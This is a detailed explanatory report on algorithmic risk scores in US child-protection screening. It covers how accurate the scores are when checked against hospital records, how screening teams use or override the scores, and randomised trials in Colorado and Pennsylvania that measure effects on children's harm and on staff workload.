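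Suppose 100 children have identical records. After listening to the calls, screeners investigate the 40 who seem to be in most danger, and 12 of them enter foster care. A model trained on those 40 will estimate a 30 percent chance of removal for every child with the same record. If investigating the other 60 would have led to three removals, the correct figure for the whole group is 15 percent, so the model's estimate is too high. The estimate would be too low if the screeners had mistakenly closed the worst cases without investigating them.

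The same gap affects the test results. Allegheny's test left out the 36,410 child-referrals that screeners had closed, so the sensitivity of 53.7 percent applies only to families that staff had already judged worth a visit. The missed cases that worry agencies most are among the closed referrals. Some of those children were referred again later, but for the rest the records cannot show what a visit would have found.

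Investigating a case can also change its outcome. If a caseworker finds a family in serious trouble and arranges help that keeps the child safely at home, the test counts a correct warning as a false alarm.

### Removal is not the same as harm

The 160 missed children in the worked example all entered foster care, which is not quite the same as having been in danger. Some of the 1,810 flagged children who stayed at home may have suffered abuse that nobody discovered, and some removals may have been unnecessary. Allegheny County DHS accepts that a model trained on removals might predict how the child welfare system responds to a family rather than the danger to the child.

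The hospital records that provided evidence against Allegheny's re-referral model can also partly test the removal model, because most children in the county use that hospital. Children on high-risk referrals later had 1.73 times the odds of a hospital visit for any injury compared with children on all other referrals, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury that suggested abuse (95 percent interval 1.34 to 1.59).

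The researchers published a similar analysis in a medical journal in 2020. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* reports abuse-related injury rates of 2.0 per 1,000 for high-risk children and 0.2 per 1,000 for low-risk children. This tenfold difference looks much more impressive than an odds ratio of 1.46, probably in part because it compares the two ends of the scale instead of the high-risk group with everyone else.

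Children with higher scores were also more likely to die or nearly die. Each extra point on the AFST's second version corresponded to about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, counting only those that occurred more than 50 days after the referral. The relationship is statistically clear, but these outcomes are so rare that no cut-off could single out the few children affected.

Hospital data from Colorado show a similar pattern. Grimon and Mills built an index from records of emergency visits, injuries and maltreatment diagnoses, which the model's developers never had. In the control group, the index rose with the risk score. Children who entered foster care also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the index than children who did not, so removal is correlated with harm, though weakly.

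To check that the scores were not simply identifying children who go to hospital a lot, the Allegheny researchers looked at cancer, which parents do not cause. Among all children, the link between risk score and cancer was weak and could have been due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group (interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly more than the 1.60 for abuse-related injury. The check therefore failed for these children, although cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise. For a separate project in San Diego County, Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* reports no relationship between risk level and visits unrelated to maltreatment.

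The Allegheny odds ratio allows a rough estimate of how many injured children the model would miss, though none of these comparisons gives the number directly. If the high-risk group holds about a quarter of the children and their odds of an abuse-related injury are 1.46 times other children's, only about a third of those injuries occur in that group, and the other two thirds happen to children below the cut-off. By this measure, the model flags a much smaller share of later abuse injuries than of later removals, more than half of which it flagged.

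The estimate may be too harsh on the model. Moon and colleagues note that agencies tend to step in when a family looks high-risk, and successful help would prevent some of the injuries the model had correctly predicted. But an investigation can also add injuries to the records, by sending a child to a doctor who finds an old one. Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after each referral for a similar reason. Hospital injury records also cover only some kinds of harm. A child who is hungry, unwashed and often alone, like the seven-year-old in the Pittsburgh teacher's call, may never appear in them.

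## What do social workers do with the score?

Accuracy tests assume that staff take the cases with the highest scores first. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams generally decided before looking at the score. They noticed very high and very low scores, paid little attention to those in between, and found reasons to dismiss scores that conflicted with their judgment. Among the 207 referrals in the transcripts, the researchers found only two where the score changed the decision.

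### Inside the screening meetings

The county was running a randomised trial of its tool, so only some teams could see the score. It videotaped 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings survived. The recordings seem to date from before the COVID-19 pandemic, when the meetings moved online, so the 2026 article describes staff getting used to an early version of the tool.

Staff had three hours of training, which stressed that the score was based on past records, did not take the new allegation into account and did not require them to do anything. Some admitted that they had not read the training material. In each meeting, the team went through the family's records, read the caller's report and discussed what to do. The team was supposed to open the score only after this discussion, then weigh it in the final decision. The average referral took about 12 minutes. The records, the report and the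 first discussion took more than ten minutes, leaving under two for the score and everything else.

When the score matched the team's decision, the discussion ended. Staff remarked that the score "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next referral. The researchers never saw anyone question a score in these cases.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated staff. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. A team that was stuck on a complicated referral opened the score and found an 8, which didn't help them decide. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which was under 5 percent for an 8 and 35 percent for a 20, but nobody discussed these percentages. Staff had to choose between two options, and they seem to have wanted a score that clearly favored one of them.

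Teams talked most about the score when it surprised them. Some made a game of guessing it first. One worker guessed 8 and said they would stick with that after learning that the score was 15. Others explained the difference by saying that the tool gave too much weight to history. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the worries about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already looked into them. Staff also suspected that the model gave too much weight to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or didn't account for the context. The team closed another referral that scored 19, this one about neglect, after a worker argued that the boy did not sound malnourished, had soap to wash with, "even if it's small pieces", and had eventually got home from school.

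Some of these objections were sound, since the model did ignore what the caller had just reported. Others were guesses, such as the assumption that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the Douglas model did not use criminal records. Staff also applied the objections selectively. Ignoring the new allegation would make a score of 2 unreliable as well as a score of 19, but no one raised this when a low score supported closing the case.

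Both decisions that changed moved towards investigation. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing the score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said they were not comfortable with the decision. The team then alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

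Eiermann and colleagues also tested for a statistical link between scores and decisions and found none (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). But the estimate is so imprecise that a score ten points higher could be associated with odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher. The conversations are better evidence than the regression, although staff knew that researchers would study them and may have behaved a little differently.

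### Do other counties show the same pattern?

Social workers who open the score do not always act on it. In Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial, staff could choose whether to consult the score, and they did so in at least 73 percent of decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score had a modest effect in the western county they studied, mainly on low-risk referrals. The effect faded over time even though staff were consulting the score more often. They suggest that staff had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it, but the model may also have become less accurate. Unreliable timestamps weakened the study because the researchers could not always tell in which sessions staff had access to the score.

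The same county offers a test of whether extreme scores get more attention. Its screen puts each referral in a coloured risk category, from "very low" in green to "very high" in red. Referrals just above and just below a boundary have almost the same predicted risk, so a jump in decisions at the boundary probably comes from the label. Haim and Vaithianathan found that staff screened in more referrals, and sent more of them for formal investigation, where "high" turned into "very high". Most of the other boundaries made no difference, but the screen-in rate unexpectedly fell where "very low" turned into "low".

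In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, Baron and colleagues found that giving supervisors the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. High scores therefore affected decisions more than they did in Douglas County. This might be partly because the Northampton supervisors received the score alongside the ordinary case records, whereas the Douglas teams opened it after they had formed a view, but no study here tested that explanation.

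### When the screen showed the wrong score

In Allegheny County, the first version of the AFST sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low, because some database queries wrongly returned zeros when a screener ran the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out the correct scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

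The researchers looked for automation bias, which means following a tool despite available information that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion, which means ignoring a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it would help. They compared decisions from August 2016 to December 2017 with those from the 19 months before the county began using the tool. They excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals on which screeners had a real choice.

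Staff took the tool into account. The county screened in about 45 percent of these referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, but the rate rose from 58 to 71 percent among those with a correct removal score of 18 or more, which should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" label.

Staff also did not follow the tool blindly. Among referrals that displayed a score from 11 to 15, screeners opened investigations for almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the screen showed the mandatory label, they opened investigations for 66 percent of referrals overall and 57 percent of those that should not have had the label. Some of the wrongly labelled referrals, however, may have had correct scores only just below the threshold.

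Among the referrals that should have carried the label, screeners took up about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58 to 71 percent, screeners should not have taken up more of the referrals with badly understated scores. Perhaps the tool's introduction made screeners read the history more carefully. The groups with large errors may also have been too small to reveal a difference, since most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

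In a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the work with regression methods, which they considered more robust. Staff still overrode most of the wrong recommendations, but they showed a slight automation bias when closing a referral needed a supervisor's approval. This fits the earlier figures, in which staff were worst at correcting mistaken mandatory labels.

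The two studies show that screeners can make up for a fault in the data. They could do so because the correct records were still in the county's system, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. They may not have noticed that the score was wrong, since a screener who read the file and ignored the score would have produced much the same pattern. Screeners would probably find it harder to catch a score that the model calculated correctly from records that misrepresent the family, because nothing in the file would contradict it.

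### Watching Allegheny's screeners at work

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited the same office twice to see how staff made decisions. They spent about 37.5 hours with nine call screeners and four supervisors, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the AFST. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes. The researchers therefore observed only 21 uses of the score directly, and the rest of their evidence comes from interviews.

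How much staff relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about a case beyond the model's data, how they rated the model's abilities against their own, and the pressure they felt from the organisation about using it. The mismatch between what the tool predicted and what screeners had to decide also affected their reliance on it.

After about five years of use, many of the workers still found the AFST a source of tension and saw it as a missed opportunity to build on their own skills. In Douglas County, by contrast, Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance to the tool in principle and no sign that staff felt threatened. The Douglas tool was new and, unlike Allegheny's, had no default screen-in.

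### Does a heavy workload change how staff use the score?

Staff may act differently when the agency is busy, although the score does not depend on workload. Tang and colleagues examined this in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated draft covering 40,647 referrals from 2017 to 2022 in an unnamed county in the north-eastern United States. The county's tool and rules match Allegheny's. An abstract from an earlier stage of the project, *Predictive Risk Models-Human Teaming and the Impacts of System Load* (2023), reports the same main findings.

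The first finding is that supervisors screen in fewer referrals when the agency has more open cases. The county had about 1,900 open cases on an average day. By the draft's estimates, another 100 open cases would cut the odds of screening in a referral by about a quarter, roughly as much as lowering the family's score by two points.

Second, staff depart from the model more often when the load is either high or low. Tang and colleagues count a departure when staff close a referral that scores 15 or more, or screen in one that scores less. By this measure, 36 percent of decisions were departures. The researchers chose the cut-off of 15 themselves. For most referrals, the county's software shows a score without recommending a decision, so staff could not have known when they were departing from the model.

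The U-shape is also less certain than it sounds. It appears for open cases but not for open investigations, the other measure of load. For open cases, the relevant part of the equation is:

log-odds of a departure = … − 0.128L + 0.0003L²

L is the number of open cases divided by ten. The U reaches its lowest point at L = 0.128 / (2 × 0.0003), or about 213, which means about 2,130 open cases. The busiest day in the data had 2,129. Because the draft rounds the second coefficient, the true lowest point could be anywhere from about 1,830 to 2,560 cases. The data may therefore show mostly the left side of a U, with departures becoming rarer as the number of open cases grows and rising little or not at all on the busiest days.

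Even a real U-shape would not mean that busy staff trust the score less, because screening in fewer referrals can itself change the number of departures from the score. Suppose 50 of 100 referrals score 15 or more. In a normal week, the agency closes 18 of these and screens in 18 of the lower-scoring ones, which makes 36 departures. In a busy week, it screens in five fewer from each group, so it closes 23 high-scoring referrals and screens in 13 low-scoring ones. The total is still 36. With a different mix of scores, the same cutback could raise or lower the total.

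Tang and colleagues think that staff improve on the model by considering capacity, which the model leaves out. That seems reasonable for the agency as a whole, but it means that a family's chance of a visit depends partly on how many other families have open cases. The researchers were still working on methods to establish cause and effect. They also cite laboratory experiments in which time pressure made people rely more on an algorithm, so pressure may work differently in a screening office, or the draft's measure may not capture reliance.

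### Useful knowledge or inconsistency?

Researchers disagree about what it means when staff overrule a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues see a safeguard, because people can use information that the model lacks or has got wrong. For example, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes an Allegheny worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The paper also reports that such judgements narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced.

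Haim and Vaithianathan are more sceptical. They accept that staff should overrule the score when the new allegation changes the assessment, but argue that otherwise ignoring it usually makes the decision worse. Teams in their county are short of time, and people under that pressure may rely on shortcuts such as a family's race or address. The old prison term shows how hard it is to tell the two readings apart. The worker may be right that it no longer matters, but whether old sentences still predict removal can be checked with a model trained on thousands of families, not from one person's experience.

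Outcomes that the agency does not control, such as injuries in later hospital records, would help show whether teams have useful information that the model lacks. Suppose 200 children score 19 and teams close the referrals of 50. If the teams have such information, those 50 should have a lower injury rate than the 150 whose families got a visit. The visits may have protected the 150, so a lower rate among the 50 would be persuasive, but an equal or higher rate would be ambiguous. The comparison should also leave out the first few weeks, as Grimon and Mills did with their hospital records.

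Agencies can test consistency directly by giving the same referral to two teams that do not confer. If the teams often disagree about which high scores to overrule, chance or personal habit must explain part of the difference. Agencies that allocate referrals by rota could also compare later injuries between families seen by teams that often overrule the score and families seen by teams that rarely do. Both groups of teams would see similar families, so a difference in injuries would show whether the extra overrides help or harm.

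The existing studies do not meet these tests. In Allegheny, caseworkers who investigated referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15 opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The screeners had therefore picked out families who needed services, but the correct score would have identified the same families. This is evidence that staff can compensate for a faulty score, but it does not show that they can improve on a correct one. The Douglas transcripts contain specific reasons that a later study could check against what happened to the children. However, they also show that staff looked for those reasons only after the score differed from their own judgment, so there is reason for caution about taking them at face value.

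### What practitioners ask for

Some requests are about the score itself, such as the one that led Allegheny to add the type of allegation to its model. The Douglas teams wanted scores that gave a clear direction, though an accurate score cannot give one for a family at medium risk. In their 2020 review, Saxena and colleagues report that child-welfare workers who use algorithms every day stress that they need to be able to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Only one study in the review had asked these workers about their concerns and needs.

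*Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews from early 2023 with 13 people in UK social work, five of them in front-line jobs. All 13 were averse to algorithms that guide decisions about people. They were much more interested in AI that would reduce their paperwork. Several distrusted their managers' promises because earlier systems had disappointed them, and one spoke of being "overpromised" and "underdelivered to" throughout their career. Four of the five front-line workers had little experience of AI in their daily work, so these are mostly views about risk scores in principle. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through a professional association.

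*Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) found similar priorities among 51 staff of two social-service agencies in Southeast Asia. In workshops in November 2023, 27 of them described the work they most wanted help with, such as turning rough notes into formal reports and writing assessments from many pages of records. The researchers then built a prototype on GPT-4 Turbo, which newer language models have since overtaken, and the other 24 staff tried it with anonymised case files in May 2024. Some said they could copy its reports straight into their own. Junior staff liked its suggestions for helping a client, and supervisors thought it could broaden a new worker's view of a case.

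Staff in the workshops also worried about clients' privacy, and that junior colleagues might rely on the tool, lose the habit of thinking cases through and miss its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues had noted that the Allegheny screeners who made up for the wrong scores in 2016 and 2017 had learned the job without a score, and that nobody knew whether people who joined later would do as well.

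## Do people come to less harm when workers see the score?

Three US counties have tested this by randomly choosing which child-protection referrals staff would see with a risk score. In a large Colorado county, children whose screening teams could see the score later had about a fifth fewer hospital visits for injuries, although that result is only moderately certain. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, people reported fewer new concerns about children whose screeners saw the score, possibly because more of those children were in foster care. The earliest trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, could not show an effect on harm in either direction.

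### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone first reported a household, software randomly assigned it to a score group or a control group. Teams opened the same screen for both groups, but it showed no score for control households. With a few exceptions, a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

To measure harm, they linked the children to hospital records from across the state, covering emergency-room visits as well as stays. These are a better test than the agency's own files, because a score that changes how staff treat a family can also change what they write down about it. Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment, starting 30 days after the referral, and combined them into a harm index. For each kind of visit, they converted a child's count x into a standard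 score:

z = (x − control-group mean) / control-group standard deviation

The index is the average of the six z-values, rescaled so that the control group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. All six kinds of visit carry equal weight, so a rare kind of visit, such as one for an assault, raises the index much more than an ordinary emergency visit.

| Kind of visit | Visits per child, control group | Change when the team could see the score | p-value |
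|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visit | 0.137 | −0.016 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 0.079 | −0.034 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −0.005 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, but none of the reductions alone has a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. The combined index fell by 0.050 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For injuries, the estimated reduction is one visit for every 29 children in the score group.

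These figures compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not the team looked at the score. If the whole benefit came from the 73 percent of decisions in which teams are known to have consulted the score, the effect in those decisions would be about 0.07 standard deviations (0.050 / 0.73).

### How firm is the result?

A p-value of 0.046 is just under the 0.05 threshold, and other reasonable analyses give values on either side of it. It is 0.027 if the count starts 60 days after the referral and 0.055 if it starts immediately. If each hospital visit counts once, however many of the six categories it belongs to, visits fall by 13 percent and the p-value is 0.10.

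The average also depends heavily on a small number of children. Grimon and Mills looked at the 1 percent of children with the highest harm index, half of whom had an urgent hospital visit at least every three months or so. This group included about 1.5 percent of the control group (roughly 31 of 2,098 children) and about 0.6 percent of the score group (roughly 16 of 2,583). Their index values ran from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 4 standard deviations above the mean in both groups, the difference in their share alone would lower the overall index by 0.0088 × 4, or 0.035, which is most of the total effect.

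An alternative version of the index records only whether a child had each kind of visit, so a few children with many visits cannot dominate it. That version fell by 0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, which could easily be chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that the score helped a few children in serious trouble than that it helped referred children in general. A tool meant to reduce missed cases ought to help those few most, but a few dozen children is a small sample. The 60 percent drop in extreme cases has a 95 percent interval of roughly 18 to 99 percent, and Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison in advance.

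Grimon and Mills have also lowered their estimate. Their abstract in a conference session programme, the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reported a 32 percent fall in injury hospitalisations. The February 2026 version of their paper reports a 21 percent fall. The abstract also reported that staff with the score investigated more low-risk and fewer high-risk children. Grimon and Mills now attribute a similar finding in an earlier draft to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never used the tool. The pattern disappeared when they removed those children.

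Short follow-up is another weakness. The hospital records end in June 2022, three months after the trial, so children referred in the last weeks had little time to be hurt and reach a hospital. Among the 3,431 children referred in the first year, the index fell by 0.062 (p = 0.032). This result is stronger than the full-sample one, as one would expect if the score works and short follow-up hides part of the effect. But Grimon and Mills had not registered the first-year analysis beforehand, so they treat the full-sample figure as the main result, which seems right.

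Before the trial began, the researchers listed injuries and emergency visits as outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments. They added the detailed hospital measures in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they received the linked records. They never registered how they would combine the measures, so the harm index was a later choice, although most of the alternatives they tried give similar answers. The list was also very long, with dozens of outcomes and several follow-up periods for many of them, so some results would probably look significant by chance.

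There were also errors in the random assignment. A software error overwrote the status of 238 children, whom Grimon and Mills excluded. After an attempted fix in March 2021, the software randomly assigned each sibling separately if the records listed no mother, then put the whole family in the score group if any sibling had been assigned to it. Three such siblings therefore had a one in eight chance of being in the control group, instead of one in two. The analysis adjusts for this. Another 80 children moved from the control group to the score group partway through because their families had merged with others. Under the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the index falls to 0.041 (p = 0.10).

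Because of these limits, a second trial that measures hospital outcomes could plausibly find a much smaller effect or none, though the limits don't make the benefit unlikely. The county is also unusual in being 92 percent white and richer than the national average.

### The agency's own outcomes barely moved

In the control group, 61.2 percent of children were referred again. The rate was 1.8 percentage points lower when workers saw the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removals from home were 0.27 points higher than the control group's 3.5 percent, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of nearly half.

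Grimon and Mills say the trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals. They find the result for re-referrals more surprising, because a safer child should attract fewer reports. One explanation is that many reports are a poor guide to danger. Re-referrals from the police, whose reports agencies often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from schools rose by 7.6 percent. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero, and splitting the reports by source after seeing a null result gives weak evidence. But re-referrals depend on what neighbours and teachers notice and choose to report, so I would not expect them to follow injuries closely.

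### Different families, the same number of visits

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children in both groups, so extra visits cannot explain the fall in harm. Teams also did not shift their visits towards children with high scores. A child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of a visit in the control group, and showing teams the score changed that very little. Grimon and Mills point out that many high-scoring children already had an open case, and the agency had investigated 30 percent of those with the top score within the past year. Another visit may add little for these families.

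Showing teams the score seems to have changed which children they chose to investigate at any given score. The main evidence comes from the children they screened out, whom nobody investigated after the first referral. Because chance had made the score and control groups alike, a difference in these children's later harm should reflect how well the teams had chosen. The harm index for screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the score group than in the control group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

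The results of the investigations are consistent with this. Caseworkers, who did not normally see the score, found injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group and about 11 percent in the score group. Among children scoring 16 to 20, control teams tended to visit those who had less hospital trouble recently and close the referrals of those who had more. Teams that saw the score did not show this tendency, although neither group could see medical records.

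If the 70 percent of children whom teams screened out were 0.06 standard deviations safer than those screened out in the control group, the 30 percent whom they visited must have been in more danger to begin with, by 0.06 × 70 / 30, or 0.14. The screened-out children account for 0.7 × 0.06, or 0.042, of the overall fall of 0.050. To account for the remaining 0.008, the visited children must have ended up about 0.03 better off than visited children in the control group, so the visits would have had to cancel all of the extra danger and slightly more. That is possible, since the estimates are imprecise, but it is a lot to expect from an investigation, which is another reason to suspect that the true effect is smaller than 0.050.

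The clearest sign of fewer missed cases is among children with the top score of 20. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, those whose referrals the team closed went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score and still closed the referral, the index was only 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.070 for the difference). This comes closer than the studies of overrides to showing that staff can tell which high scores to set aside. A default screen-in that sent someone to every child scoring 20 might have prevented considerable harm in the control group, but there would have been much less harm to prevent once teams could see the score.

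Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children who lost a visit under this rule would be no worse off, which favours the model. Even so, the rule would have done no better than teams with the score unless each visit had an implausibly large benefit. The difference between the two was not statistically clear, and no group in the trial worked under such a rule.

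### Did the score free attention for the new allegation?

Grimon and Mills propose that the score helped by sparing the team the tedious work of summarizing a family's history. Suppose a family has nine old referrals about drug use, and a caller now reports a burn on the youngest child's arm. Without a score, the team may spend much of its time working out how much risk the old referrals suggest. With a score of 17, the team already has a summary and can ask what is different this time and who was looking after the child.

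If this is right, the score should help most with complicated referrals, and it did. The fall in harm came almost entirely from the half of referrals where the team's notes contained a question mark or a word such as "unclear". The same was true of referrals that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and of children who had recently had a worrying kind of hospital visit.

The notes give weaker support. A language-processing model sorted them into 131 topics and used the topics to predict whether the team had seen a score. Its AUC was about 0.55, so the discussions differed only slightly. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time (p = 0.039).

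The list of time words includes "new", "current" and "now", but also "past", "prior", "previous" and an abbreviation for "history". A team that talked more about the family's past, but not about the new allegation, would produce the same increase. The registry entry listed words suggesting that a child might be injured as a particular interest. Those words would have tested attention to the allegation more directly, but neither of the paper's two word lists measures them.

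Another possible explanation is that opening the tool reminded staff to take the family's history seriously, whatever score appeared. For 11 percent of children in the score group, the team looked for a score but could not get one, and those children fared about the same as the control group. This is weak evidence against the reminder explanation, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the full trial. Grimon and Mills accept that they cannot settle the question.

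The attention theory may explain why Eiermann and colleagues found that the score hardly ever changed a decision in Douglas County. Teams there were supposed to open it only after discussing the referral, when it could do little to redirect their attention. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams saw the score before deliberating. Nobody has directly tested whether the order matters, although an agency could do so cheaply by randomising when the score appears.

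### Northampton: more placements, fewer new referrals

Baron and colleagues followed 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. They found that later maltreatment referrals fell, while placements and services rose for the children at highest predicted risk. They found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

The supervisors had to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny, and the study's title refers to investigations, so the score may have been used after screening. If so, the study tested a different decision from the one in Colorado. Supervisors would have been deciding how closely to watch a case and how far to take it, after the decision about whether anyone should visit.

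The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but foster care can lower that number without making anyone safer. A child who has left home cannot be maltreated there, and teachers and neighbours have less reason to report the parents. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 high-risk children would normally be referred again, and that the score leads to 50 additional placements. If half of those 50 would otherwise have been referred again, and none are while in care, the number of children referred again drops from 500 to 475. This 5 percent fall would occur whether the 50 children had been in danger or safe at home.

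Baron and Lombardo recognise the underlying problem in a separate study of individual investigators, which they presented with two colleagues at the American Economic Association session. They trained a model only on children who stayed at home, because later maltreatment is not observed for children in foster care.

Counting re-referrals only among children who stayed at home would not make the comparison fair in Northampton. If the score leads supervisors to place in care the children most likely to be reported again, those left at home will look safer than the equivalent children in the control group, even if nothing has improved for them. A stricter check would be to count every additional placed child as re-referred and see whether re-referrals still fell. Hospital records would be better still, because they continue while a child is in care.

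Referrals are also biased in the other direction, because families who receive services meet more professionals, many of whom must report their suspicions. If the additional services led to more reports, maltreatment could have fallen by more than referrals did. Which bias is stronger depends mainly on how many of the additional interventions were placements and how long the children stayed in care.

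Even if maltreatment really fell, it would still be unclear whether the additional placements were worth it, because removing a child can cause harm that doesn't appear in referrals. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, the apparent benefit came without a detectable rise in removals.

### The earlier trial in Douglas County

Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* web page. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman examined whether the score changed decisions to investigate, later referrals, foster-care placements and the time each decision took.

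Grimon and Mills report that discussions in the trial were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what happened to the children afterwards. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's evaluators, call its impact unexpectedly modest. The trial is best read as leaving open whether the score reduces harm.

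The pandemic was partly responsible, as it disrupted the months in which later referrals and placements would have appeared. The other reason was the method of assignment. Chance decided whether a particular team could see scores on a particular day, so a family that came up again got a fresh draw. If half of all meetings have the score, the probability that a family with n referrals is seen with it at least once is:

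1 − (1/2)ⁿ

If each referral is randomised separately with even odds of showing the score, the chance that workers see a family's score at least once is 50 percent after one referral and 87.5 percent after three. Most control families with long histories therefore stop being controls, and these families are the most likely to come to harm. Comparing families by their first assignment understates the effect, because workers later see the scores of many families in the control group. Comparing families whose scores were ever shown with those whose scores never were is worse, because the second group consists mostly of families whom nobody reported again.

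Randomizing by team and day works well for studying the meeting itself, such as how long it lasts, but randomizing by household is much better for measuring harm. Children in Grimon and Mills's trial had 2.2 referrals on average, so randomizing again at each referral would have put many of them in both groups and made the groups much harder to compare.

### Who built the tools, and who tested them?

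The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, built both Colorado tools. In Douglas County it worked with the county's human-services department. Its methodology report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), describes the trial there as an independent evaluation. Eiermann and colleagues state that none of them helped develop the tool.

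The separation between developers and researchers was less complete in the larger county. Grimon, at Stockholm University, and Mills, at the University of Notre Dame, obtained the hospital data and did the analysis. But the developers ran the software that assigned families to groups, handled the repair that went wrong, and passed the assignments to the researchers. The study is also part of a wider research programme led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Vaithianathan developed the tool with colleagues at the centre. The study's AEA RCT Registry entry originally listed an investigator from the Auckland university, but that name was later removed.

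There is no sign that any of this affected the findings, and a developer's help is hard to avoid when the trial has to run inside the developer's software. Grimon and Mills also disclose the assignment errors in detail. Still, the developers controlled the assignment in the only trial with hospital outcomes, so a repeat by a team that handles its own randomisation would be useful.

### Why the routes to benefit differ

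High scores led to more intervention in Northampton but not in the larger Colorado county, where staff seem to have opened slightly fewer preventive-service cases for high-scoring children and more for low-scoring ones. If the benefits in both trials were real, the score directed help to the riskiest families in Northampton, while in the Colorado county it helped staff choose better among families at every level of risk.

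The stage at which workers used the score could explain much of this. A screening team must decide whether the new allegation justifies a visit under state law, and a long history can't make up for the lack of such an allegation. If Northampton's supervisors used the score once a case was under way, that question was already settled, and a high score gave them a direct reason to look harder. The Colorado teams also had to decide unanimously, so a single worried member had to persuade the rest.

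The difference between the two trials' results may also be smaller than it looks. The Colorado trial could not rule out that removals rose by nearly half, so some of what Baron and colleagues found in Northampton could have happened in Colorado without being detected. Because the trials report different outcomes, nobody knows whether Northampton's children had fewer injuries. Neither trial could detect a change in deaths, which are far too rare to study in a trial of under 5,000 children.

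## Does the score reduce workload?

A risk score could save work if staff decided referrals faster, opened fewer investigations or had less to do in each one. There is little evidence that any of these happens. In the Colorado trial with hospital outcomes, seeing the score barely changed how long teams spent on a referral or how many children they investigated. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate had been falling until the county introduced the AFST, and then levelled off. A later evaluation found a small rise. Some work also moved from one group of staff to another, which the investigation rate does not measure.

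### Minutes per decision

Teams in the Colorado trial took 11 minutes on average to decide a referral. Grimon and Mills found that discussions were slightly shorter when teams could see the score, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When they accounted for how many of the day's other referrals had a score, they estimated that discussions with a score were about eight seconds longer if half of the others had one. The share of discussions that lasted 15 minutes or more did not change.

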